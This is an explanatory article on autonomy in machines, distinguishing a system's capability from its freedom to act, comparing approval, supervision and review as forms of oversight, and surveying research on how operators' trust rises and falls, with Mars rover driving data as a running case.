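# Self-sufficiency, human oversight and operator trust in autonomous systems

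## What self-sufficiency, self-directedness, oversight and trust mean

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out tasks without a person controlling each step. Examples include robot lawnmowers, planetary rovers, driverless vehicles, and software agents that edit code or pay invoices. The operator is the person who assigns the system work, supervises it or must take over from it. Operators tend to trust a system that performs well, and then to watch it less. Whether it is safe to watch the system less depends on what it can do, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone could still step in. These matters need separate names because in ordinary speech people lump them together as "autonomy" and "trust".

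### Two meanings of autonomy

Suppose a household owns a robot lawnmower that can cut the whole lawn, steer round the flowerbeds and return to its charger without help. The owner has small children, so she lets it run only while she stands at the window with the stop button in her hand. The household also has a thermostat, which it leaves to run the heating all winter without checking it. The thermostat can't do this job alone, because its sensor has drifted by several degrees and its display shows a warm temperature when the house is cold.

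The mower has self-sufficiency, the ability to carry out a given task in given conditions without help. It lacks self-directedness, the freedom to choose and carry out actions without outside control. The thermostat has self-directedness but lacks self-sufficiency. Neither property entails the other. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) traces them to two everyday senses of "autonomous", which can describe a person capable of living independently or a region that governs itself. Its example of a capable machine given little freedom is NASA's early Mars rovers. They could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been so costly that a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail.

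Bradshaw and colleagues call the rover case under-reliance, which means withholding work or freedom that a system could handle. The opposite error, giving a system more freedom than its abilities justify, they call over-trust. (They plot the two properties as the axes of a chart, on which these errors occupy opposite corners.)

Self-sufficiency is relative to a task and a setting. A home thermostat that works well in a hallway would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A system's competence envelope is the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs adequately. Self-directedness is limited by the authorised scope, which is the set of actions and resources that the people responsible for the system allow it to use. The authorised scope changes only when those people change it, but the competence envelope can shrink without anyone deciding that it should, as it does when a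 thermostat's sensor drifts.

Human oversight is a person's ability and opportunity to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or change it. Oversight limits a system's self-directedness but not its self-sufficiency, since the mower cuts just as well when its owner is watching from the window. A more capable system therefore need not be less supervised. If the manufacturer doubled the range of the mower's obstacle sensor, the owner could still watch it as closely as she does now.

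Freedom trades off against control almost by definition. Any trade-off between capability and oversight is indirect, and arises because oversight takes people's time. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, a major reason for making machines more self-sufficient is to relieve their operators, to the point where people can trust the machine to direct itself. An owner who buys a mower to save an hour a week gains very little if they spend that hour watching it. Better performance therefore gives people a motive to withdraw oversight. How often they act on that motive, and whether they are right to, are empirical questions.

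### Three forms of oversight

A person can oversee an action before it happens, while it happens or after it has happened. The costs are quite different.

Approval means that a person accepts or rejects an action before the system takes it. The system shows a request, called an approval prompt, and waits for the answer. More prompts take more of the person's time. Forty a day take twenty minutes if each answer needs half a minute, and the system is idle whenever the person is unavailable. Some tasks are too urgent for this wait. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without a person in the loop because, as Bradshaw and colleagues explain, the delay of a signal to Earth and back would have kept a spacecraft from responding to urgent problems.

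Under supervision, the system acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can intervene. That person has to pay attention throughout, including during the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Buyers of automation easily overlook this work. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists the belief that automation reduces the need for staff as one of its myths, and points out that operators take on the additional task of monitoring the automation. Supervision also works only if the person can react faster than the harm unfolds.

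Review happens after the action, using a log or the results. It usually takes the least effort of the three, since the reviewer can choose when to do it and check only a sample. The reviewer cannot stop the action under review, but can change what the system does next and, where possible, undo the damage. Review alone is therefore reasonable oversight when the damage is reversible, as when the mower cuts the lawn too short and the grass grows back, but poor oversight when it is not, as when the mower cuts a garden hose in half.

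These forms of oversight also limit a system's freedom to different degrees. A system that needs approval for an action cannot take the action on its own. A supervised system is free to act until somebody steps in, and a system whose actions are only reviewed afterwards is free when it acts. A firm can mix these forms, for instance by requiring approval for payments above a certain sum and reviewing smaller ones at the end of the month.

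The less a person watches a system, the more it has to get right without correction. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that people expect more capability from a system before they will depend on it with little or no monitoring.

### Trust and its three grounds

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people in organisations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The truster is willing because he or she expects the other party to do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control what happens. By this definition, an operator trusts a system when he or she is willing to risk harm from its actions because of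 what he or she expects it to do.

Vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and from cooperation under control. An employee who knows for certain that a manager will punish whoever brings bad news is less willing to bring any. People work readily with colleagues they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, because they then have little to lose. Similarly, the mower's owner risks little while her thumb is on the stop button, so her weekly use of the machine is weak evidence that she trusts it.

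Mayer and colleagues reduced earlier lists of what makes a person seem trustworthy, one of them ten items long, to three grounds:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone achieve results within a particular domain. A firm may trust an analyst with technical work and still not let him call an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the truster believes that the other wants to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
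- Integrity is the truster's perception that the other keeps to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable.

Each ground for trust can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a junior colleague may keep a mistake from an expert and honest mentor because the mentor has no particular attachment to her. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

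Of the three grounds for trust, ability carries over to machines most easily. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on automated equipment, matches each ground with a kind of information about the machine. Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the machine does and has done, including how reliably. Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose, which takes the place of benevolence, is why the designers built the machine and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

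Máté and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that benevolence and integrity do not apply directly to a system, because it cannot intend good or be honest in the way a person can. They would define benevolence by the designers' intent and integrity by valid and transparent operation. Their own model has two components, the system's ability and its "assessability", meaning how well the people concerned can evaluate and verify its behaviour. Devitt (2018) similarly suggests in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that honesty and good motives should perhaps be asked of the engineers and companies behind a system rather than of the system.

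This criticism is convincing for benevolence but less so for integrity, which Mayer and colleagues define as keeping to principles that the truster accepts, whether or not the party has good intentions. For a machine, the relevant principles are its limits, such as where it may go, which files it may change and when it must stop and ask. If a mower crosses the boundary wire and cuts the neighbour's grass faultlessly, it has shown ability but failed on integrity in this sense, and its owner has good reason to trust it less.

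### Trustworthiness and calibration

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust for a given task in given conditions. It is a property of the system, while trust is a state of the person, and either can be high when the other is low. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people to trust it, because people infer trustworthiness from limited and sometimes irrelevant cues.

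Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust may lead people to use automation where they should not, while distrust may lead them to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

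Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An owner has poor resolution if she trusts a mower that gets stuck once in a hundred runs only slightly more than one that gets stuck once in five. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An owner with high specificity trusts the steering more than the obstacle sensor, and trusts the whole machine less once it starts to rain. These measures matter because a person can be well calibrated on average and wrong in every particular case. For example, if a mower is excellent on flat ground and bad on slopes, an owner with the same middling trust in it everywhere trusts it too much on slopes and too little on the flat.

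Lee and See measure trust only against capability. The mower's owner also needs to know whether it will stay inside the wire, and she can be wrong about that even if she knows how well it cuts. The term "over-trust" has two uses. Lee and See use it to describe an attitude, while Bradshaw and colleagues use it to describe the freedom that people grant a system. The two usually go together, but a manager under pressure to cut costs may give a system a lot of freedom while privately doubting it.

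### Stated trust and actual reliance

Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as leaving a task to the system or approving an action without checking it. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by the operator's beliefs about the machine. In their account, this attitude shapes an intention, which leads to reliance if circumstances permit.

Two hypothetical clerks, Ruth and Omar, use the same program, which prepares payments and shows an approval prompt for each one. On a questionnaire, Ruth rates her trust in the program 6 out of 7, and Omar rates his 3. Ruth still opens every invoice before she accepts, because she could lose her job over a wrong payment. Omar has forty prompts and ten minutes until the bank's deadline, so he accepts them all unread. Omar relies on the program far more than Ruth does, even though he reports trusting it less, and his approvals provide no real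 oversight.

Mayer and colleagues' model explains Ruth's behaviour. They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation and take the risk only if their trust is greater, so people with the same trust score of 6 may delegate freely when little is at stake and check constantly when a lot is. They also treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk, so more checking indicates less reliance. Omar's behaviour has more to do with the constraints that Lee and See list. Workload, lack of time, operators' confidence in their own skill and the effort of switching the automation on can all change what operators do while their trust stays the same.

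Researchers have found gaps between trust and reliance in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite work in which people say they trust an AI system and then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either. Devitt gives the example of people who accept privacy policies they consider unreasonable, from companies they do not trust, because they want the service.

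Everett and colleagues point out that many trust questionnaires mix questions about trust ("Do you trust ChatGPT?") with questions about the system's qualities ("Is ChatGPT reliable?"). A high score may therefore reflect a good opinion of the system more than a willingness to depend on it. A finding that "trust increased" means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers used a questionnaire or observed people's behavior.

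### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject most of this vocabulary because they hold that trust requires a party that has motives and can act out of good will or respond to a commitment. In an example that Devitt repeats, people rely on a shelf to hold their books but do not trust it. On this view, people can likewise rely on a computer but not trust it, however complicated it is. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust lends the objection some support, since it covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. The objection is also a useful reminder that, as Bradshaw and colleagues insist, only people bear responsibility for what a machine does.

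But whether a machine can take part in a relationship of trust is a separate question from whether people treat it as if it could. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See leave volition out of their definition. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or automation, will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. This operational definition ties the word to things a researcher can measure. It is enough for studying oversight, since it describes the operator and assumes nothing about the machine's motives. Speaking only of "reliance" would be stricter, but it would leave no word for the attitude that Ruth has more of than Omar.

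## Matching a system's freedom of action to its capability

The chart on which Bradshaw and colleagues place over-trust and under-reliance has self-sufficiency along the bottom, from low to high, and self-directedness up the side. They label the four corners as follows:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| High self-directedness | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| Low self-directedness | Burden | Under-reliance |

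The "burden" corner is for machines that can do little alone and have little freedom to act, such as a mower that its owner must steer around every flowerbed by remote control. The mower is safe enough because its freedom matches its ability, but steering it is about as much work as pushing it.

If the manufacturer adds good sensors but the owner still steers by hand, the result is under-reliance. The loss is easy to overlook because nothing breaks. If the owner instead puts the remote control away without improving the mower, the result is over-trust, because the mower can now go anywhere but can't tell a flowerbed from a lawn. Over-trust is usually the more dangerous error, and people may discover it only through an accident.

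Bradshaw and colleagues label a machine that is both capable and independent "not well understood", because people often struggle to work with it when they cannot tell what it is doing. Although it sounds like the goal, a mower with good sensors and freedom to go anywhere in the garden falls into this category.

### Moving up the diagonal

Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to increase capability and freedom together, moving up the 45-degree diagonal that starts at burden. For example, a designer would improve the mower's obstacle sensor before letting the mower out of the owner's sight. Bradshaw and colleagues call the balance between capability and freedom dynamic, so keeping it can also mean reducing the system's freedom.

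The chart has no units, and its 45-degree line is not a formula. The ability needed to justify a given amount of freedom depends on how serious an error would be. A mower that gets stuck once in a hundred runs is a good mower, since somebody can free it. A Mars rover that got permanently stuck once in a hundred drives would have an even chance of ending its mission within 69 drives. Bradshaw and colleagues allow for this when they observe that people commonly restrict a machine whose abilities look inadequate, particularly where an error could be disastrous.

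Giving a machine more freedom doesn't eliminate the operator's work, because someone still has to monitor it. Bradshaw and colleagues also point to the "law of stretched systems", the idea that people use any improvement to work harder or faster. An owner who no longer has to steer her mower may take on the neighbour's lawn too, which gives her more mowing to monitor.

Matching freedom to capability doesn't solve the problem in the top right corner either. Suppose the mower is capable enough for all the freedom it has, but it halts in the middle of the lawn with no light or message. It may be waiting for the rain to pass, or it may have jammed, so the owner doesn't know whether to leave it alone or fetch a screwdriver. David Woods, one of the paper's four authors, calls such machines "strong silent automation" because they don't give people the signals needed to predict and control them.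 A machine is even more dangerous if it also ignores instructions when something goes wrong.

Poor understanding can also destroy the balance. If the owner can't see that the mower has stopped being competent, she has no reason to restrict it. The remedies are better displays and controls, and making the mower better at mowing is no substitute.

### Why self-sufficiency depends on the situation

A system's place on the chart is not fixed. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every task and situation. They give the example of a US Navy SEAL. Most people would call him highly autonomous, but he depends on his teammates, and the team depends on the wider mission.

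The range of situations a machine can handle depends on the assumptions its designers made about its task and surroundings, and a change in the weather can be enough to make those assumptions false.

For example, suppose the owner's lawn slopes down to a pond. In June she tests the mower a dozen times on dry grass, and it always stops within ten centimetres of the boundary wire. She then lets it run unattended, which is reasonable. In October it rains for a week. The mower's software and its permission to run alone haven't changed, but on wet grass it slides for a metre after braking and ends up in the pond. On the chart it has moved left without moving down, from a justified position near the top right into over-trust, although the owner made no new decision. Her tests accurately measured how well the mower stops, but only on dry grass.

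The owner could prevent this by noticing the rain and keeping the mower in, or the mower could have a rain sensor that holds it in its dock. The sensor is more dependable than the owner's memory, but it covers only the change the designer thought of, so it would not respond to a layer of dry leaves.

### How much freedom NASA gives its Mars rovers

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues wrote about the early Mars rovers. NASA has since given a rover much more freedom, and its engineers have published detailed figures.

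*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rovers for NASA, describes the older routine for planning rover drives. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, so a radio signal takes some twelve minutes to get there and nobody can steer a rover in real time. For 28 years, human "drivers" studied the terrain, sketched a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and sent the plan to the rover.

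Curiosity, which landed in 2012, drove only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Distrust was probably not the only reason, since engineers who trusted the navigation software, AutoNav, could still have avoided it because it was slow. Curiosity drove at about 20 metres an hour with an earlier version of AutoNav, while Perseverance can reach 120, according to JPL's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*.

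Perseverance landed in February 2021. IEEE Spectrum puts its autonomous share at about 90% by its 1,312th sol, or Martian day. The mission's engineers give a breakdown of the first 30 kilometres, up to sol 1,265, in a paper by Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*:

| What the rover does while driving | Share of distance |
|---|---|
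| Maps the terrain and steers round hazards | 75% |
| Maps the terrain and stops before a hazard | 1% |
| Maps the terrain but does not use the map to predict hazards | 15% |
| Drives without mapping the terrain | 9% |

Verma and colleagues also report a figure of over 90%, which counts the first three rows. But in the third row the rover does not judge whether the ground ahead is safe, so 75% is the better measure of self-directed driving. This is still about twelve times Curiosity's share, if NASA counted the two rovers in the same way.

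People set the limits even for that 75%. Before a long autonomous drive, they mark waypoints, "keep-in" zones and "keep-out" zones on images taken from orbit, and the rover finds its own way within these limits. The zones are part of its authorised scope.

### What justified the change

One reason for the change was that autonomy no longer slowed rovers down. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, so it can analyse the terrain while it drives. Its fully autonomous drives averaged 92 metres an hour, compared with 83 for drives without hazard prediction. Verma and colleagues say that the team often chooses autonomy because the speeds are comparable.

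In September 2021, on sol 200, the rover drove 167 metres with AutoNav, which Verma described at the time as the farthest any Mars rover had driven autonomously in one sol. The team had used photographs from the helicopter Ingenuity to check the planned route into the area ahead. By sol 753 the rover had raised its one-sol record to 331 metres. Its longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*.

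In the summer of 2023, the rover faced a harder test at Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field denser than any it had met before. Driving round it would have taken weeks, so the team sent the rover straight through. The planned route was 520 metres long, but the rover drove 759. NASA attributes much of the difference to AutoNav steering round rocks that the planners could not see in the orbital images. This is good evidence of self-sufficiency, because the rover had to find its own way round obstacles that the human plan did not account for.

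But a good record is evidence of how a system performs on the kinds of ground it has already covered. In March 2024, on sol 1,096, Perseverance entered more complex terrain, and several drives ended early because AutoNav could find no safe path. For two months, human planners guided the rover only as far as they could safely see. It averaged 43 metres per driving sol in that period, compared with 130 on its AutoNav drives. The change in terrain resembles the wet lawn, except that the rover stopped when it could find no safe path, and its operators then reduced its freedom.

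The operators could not predict the limits of AutoNav's competence. Earlier in the mission, they had expected trouble in an area with many boulders west of a site called Emerald Lake, but AutoNav got through it fairly easily.

Afterwards a special team reviewed the rover's settings and found some of them stricter than necessary. It cut the required clearance under the rover's belly from 25 to 20 centimetres and raised the steepest tilt that AutoNav could plan for from 16 to 20 degrees. The two slow months were therefore perhaps partly a case of under-reliance, since the software settings ruled out some ground that the rover could physically handle. The chart treats ability and permission as separate, but when engineers write cautious limits into the software, an observer who sees a rover stop cannot easily tell whether it lacked the ability or the permission to continue.

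When the rover reached the steep rim of the crater, the team ran thousands of simulated drives and then raised the planning limit on tilt again, to 24 degrees. This gave AutoNav more freedom to choose a route. The team did not change the emergency stop, which halts the rover if its actual tilt, checked eight times a second, exceeds 25 degrees. AutoNav then stopped running out of paths, but on loose sand four out of five drives in one two-week stretch ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The simulations had been useful evidence about tilt, but the rover still needed its independent check on slip.

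Some hazards don't appear on the rover's map. On sols 896 and 897, its wheels jammed against rocks that were firmly buried except for a small tip. AutoNav maps the shape of the surface, so it can't detect how deep a rock goes. The team responded by avoiding turns on the spot in that terrain. Later, when repeated stalls threatened to damage the steering motors' brakes, the team halted all driving until it had a solution.

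With hindsight, the cautious engineers of the early rovers probably gave up some useful driving. But nobody can pull a stuck rover out of the sand on Mars, and the engineers had neither Perseverance's computer nor its driving record. The chart shows freedom that a machine could have used, but its operators did not always have good reason to grant it at the time.

### Drives that an AI model planned

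In December 2025 JPL used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to choose the waypoints that human planners normally choose for the Perseverance rover. The model ran on Earth, where it analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. JPL reported in January 2026 that Perseverance drove 210 metres with these waypoints on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

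The model drafted the routes without input from human route planners, as JPL says, but it had little freedom to act. Engineers ran its commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. On the surface, the rover still chose between possible paths by itself. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes software that let the rover's planners see afterwards why it chose one path over another.

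In the chart's terms, JPL tested the model's self-sufficiency at route planning while keeping its self-directedness low. It is sensible to test the first before increasing the second. Two successful drives are encouraging, but they provide far less evidence than the team has for AutoNav, and little evidence of what would happen without the checks.

### The case against levels of autonomy

Engineers more often describe autonomy as a ladder than as a chart with two axes. The ladder runs from a person doing everything to the machine working with no human involved. The best-known example is probably the car industry's SAE Levels of Driving Automation. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes similar ladders for ships, farm machinery, trains and surgical robots.

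In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues report that the members unanimously found the definitions of these levels irrelevant to the military's real problems. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, which change over time and often run at once, and that people and computers can divide each function differently. The levels originally helped people describe what was happening in a system, but planners then misread them as steps in a development programme, each harder to build than the last.

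No single level of autonomy would suit both driving and instrument placement on the Perseverance rover. It steers round boulders without human approval, but after it grinds a patch of rock, it always waits for people on Earth before placing two of its instruments over the patch. These instruments work within five centimetres of the rock, and nobody can predict exactly how grinding will change its surface.

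Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not form a consistent order. A machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, like the thermostat with the drifting sensor. This thermostat ranks near the top of a scale that measures only independence from people, and the scale does not show that it is dangerous. They also complain that using levels means treating very different kinds of work as interchangeable, and that levels give designers little guidance on what to build or how people and machines should support each other.

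A more precise number does not remove the difficulty. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, criticise level charts as easy to understand but subjective, and offer a formula instead:

$$A = I\,(1 - e^{-C/\lambda})$$

Here *A* is autonomy, *I* is the system's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, *C* is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark complexity. A machine that sticks labels on bottles the same way every time scores close to zero however independent it is, because its task involves no choices. The measure therefore separates autonomy from simple automation. But it gives the same score, 0.63, to a fully independent machine doing a task of benchmark complexity and to a machine with an independence of 0.63 doing an almost infinitely complex task, even though the two need quite different supervision.

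The formula also assumes that the system performs satisfactorily. Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that anyone can make a system highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom and cutting off outside input, but most systems would then perform badly. Their score therefore cannot be used to detect over-trust, because it already assumes that the system is competent.

### What levels are still good for

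People still use levels because they are brief. Porter and colleagues, who want to replace levels, concede that they have helped people from different fields compare systems and discuss which jobs to automate. Some US states have written the SAE levels into law. A legislator or an insurer may only need to know who must be ready to take the wheel, and a chart full of qualifications would be worse for that purpose.

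A level of autonomy has to mean the same thing to everyone. Porter and colleagues mention a car scale on which Level 3 keeps a human in reserve to take control, and a ship scale on which Level 3 does not. Carmakers have invented "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to avoid uncertainty about where Level 3 begins. A British minister told Parliament that the SAE levels were not precise enough for technical standards. A level can be a useful label for one function within one industry if the industry has agreed who does what, but it is not evidence that a system is safe at that level.

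The alternative that Porter and colleagues propose, INSYTE, rates a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, which they group into four pairs:

- System design covers how far the system works without explicit instructions, and how well it adapts to uncertainty and change.
- Functionality covers the range of its tasks and their complexity.
- Operating environment covers how varied and how changeable the surroundings are in which it can do its job.
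- Operational independence covers how far it can do without human intervention, and how far it can do without constant monitoring.

An assessor uses descriptions of each level to assign eight scores, then plots them on a radar chart. There are 6⁸ possible combinations, or about 1.7 million, so two systems at the same level on a single scale can look very different here. Scoring intervention separately from monitoring is particularly useful. A mower that never needs help but that somebody must watch all the time would score high on intervention and low on monitoring.

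An INSYTE assessment would also have warned the mower's owner. The mower would have scored low on coping with varied surroundings, since it was competent only on dry grass, but high on independence from monitoring, since she planned to leave it unattended. Porter and colleagues recommend comparing what a system can handle with how much supervision its operator is supposed to provide.

INSYTE is less clear about how to treat permission. It defines both kinds of independence as capacities of the system, but assessors are supposed to rate the system as its developers intend people to use it. An early Mars rover that could drive alone but was not allowed to might therefore score high or low, depending on whether the assessor rated its capacity or its intended use. Anyone who uses INSYTE to decide how much freedom a system should have would need to record separately what the system is authorised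 to do.

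## How good performance builds trust and leads operators to step back

Most operators have far less evidence about a system than Perseverance's engineers did, and they judge it by watching it work.

Suppose a new clerk, Nina, joins Ruth and Omar and starts using the payment program. In her first month she checks 200 payments against their invoices and finds every one correct. She comes to expect the next payment to be correct too, so she trusts the program enough to let it go out unchecked, even though she would have to answer for a mistake. In her second month she opens only the invoices above £1,000, so she has given up most of her checking without anyone deciding that she should.

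The sequence can break at any step. If Nina couldn't recognise a wrong payment, her expectation would be unreliable. Trust also doesn't always reduce checking, as Ruth's case shows. Researchers have mostly tested the steps one or two at a time, and some links between them are weaker than Nina's story suggests.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on these steps are by Neville Moray and John Lee, who later wrote the trust review with See. In their 1992 study, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults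 on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after the faults.

Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give its form, in which *t* is the number of the trial and *e* is random variation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Trust}(t) = {} & \phi_1\,\text{Trust}(t-1) + A_1\,\text{Performance}(t) + A_1\phi_2\,\text{Performance}(t-1) \\
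& + A_2\,\text{Fault}(t) + A_2\phi_3\,\text{Fault}(t-1) + e(t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term carries over part of the trust from the previous trial. The next two add the effects of the plant's performance on this trial and the previous one. Faults have their own terms, so a fault can lower trust even if the operator compensates by hand and maintains the plant's output. Because the equation includes the previous trial's fault, trust can stay low for a while after the pump is working again. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) likewise found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials.

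The close link between performance and trust may be partly due to how the question was worded. Lee and Moray told participants that they would assess "the plant's performance" on its predictability and dependability, as well as their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this wording may have led people to base their trust ratings on performance alone.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

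Whether people hand over a task also depends on how well they think they could do it themselves. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of Lee and Moray's 1994 paper, people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability, and take manual control when their confidence is greater.

Suppose Nina's trust in the payment program is 6 out of 10. Her confidence in her own ability is 9 for domestic invoices and 3 for foreign ones with customs charges. By this rule, she will type in the domestic payments herself and leave the foreign ones to the program, although she trusts it equally with both. This is a problem for oversight because she hands over the payments she is least able to check.

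Lee's thesis gives some idea of how well the rule works. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. The fit is very good, although the biases account for part of it. Lee found a similar result in another experiment with different faults, where the biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

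But people did not always hand over control when they should have. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe accidents. When a disturbance made it hard to run the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the process failed catastrophically. When a fault disabled the automatic controllers, operators did switch to manual. They were more willing to take control than to give it up, so people may not step back even when they lack the skill to run the process themselves.

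### How strong the links are

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people in a simulated warehouse used automation more when they had higher trust in it and lower self-confidence. When participants had to detect hostile ships, their use of automation also depended on how hard they felt they were working.

Patton also collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they relied on automation. The average was only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. The three correlations she lists from Lee and Moray's 1992 work, which had 18 participants, are all slightly negative. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily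 depend on it more.

The sequence can still hold despite this low correlation, because the correlation compares different people and the sequence describes one person over time. Ruth may trust the program more than Omar does and still rely on it less, while each of them relies on it more after a good month than after a bad one. Patton found that in experiments that varied a system's reliability, both trust and reliance tended to rise with it. However, the low correlation does rule out using a trust questionnaire to predict which members of staff will stop checking.

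The link between trust and checking seems somewhat stronger, but there is little data on it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports that operators running a similar simulated process used the automation they trusted, and monitored it less the more they trusted it. Patton puts the average correlation between trust and monitoring at −0.31, after leaving out a study in which people had to click for extra information. But that average comes from three correlations in two papers, and one of the correlations is Muir and Moray's own, from six participants. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) tried to replicate Muir and Moray's study with a simulated pasteuriser, but the pattern of results did not match.

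*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) measured intervention more directly. Eleven students had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball while supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. They could interrupt the robot and take over with a joystick. Their average trust was 7.4 on an 11-point scale after the robot succeeded by itself and 6.6 after it failed.

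From these data, Mangalindan and Srivastava estimated how likely a supervisor was to interrupt the robot. For a participant coping well with the ball (8 on the ten-point engagement scale), their formula gives a 21% chance of interrupting a difficult collection when trust is 4 and a 9% chance when trust is 9. For easy collections, the chance is about 1% at either level of trust. If this holds more widely, trust affects oversight most on difficult tasks, where the robot is also more likely to fail. However, the sample was small, and the students lost only points if the robot dropped something.

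### A simple model of updating

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a model that needs only the system's record of successes and failures. It gives trust as a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is the accumulated evidence in the system's favour and *b* is the evidence against it. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount, usually a larger one, to *b*. The starting values stand for the person's attitude before any experience with the system. (Formally, trust follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, and the fraction is its average.)

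Suppose, purely for illustration, that Nina starts with *a* = *b* = 2, a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 5.

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| After 55 more successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

One wrong payment undoes much of the trust Nina gained from 20 correct ones, and her trust does not fully recover until she has seen 55 more correct payments.

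Good experimental evidence shows that failures change trust more than successes do. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a memory test with an automated adviser. In each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the adviser's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's own answers, and incorrect advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Earlier studies had found the same imbalance with only one or two failures per participant, so the shock of a rare failure might have explained it. In this experiment the adviser was wrong in up to 30% of trials, and failures still had the larger effect.

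Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials. Its typical error in predicting a person's trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation. The comparison was not quite fair, because Guo and Yang adapted the rival models to use only the drones' record. The new model also did not fit everyone, since some people's trust swung widely throughout and four participants reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

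### What the model leaves out

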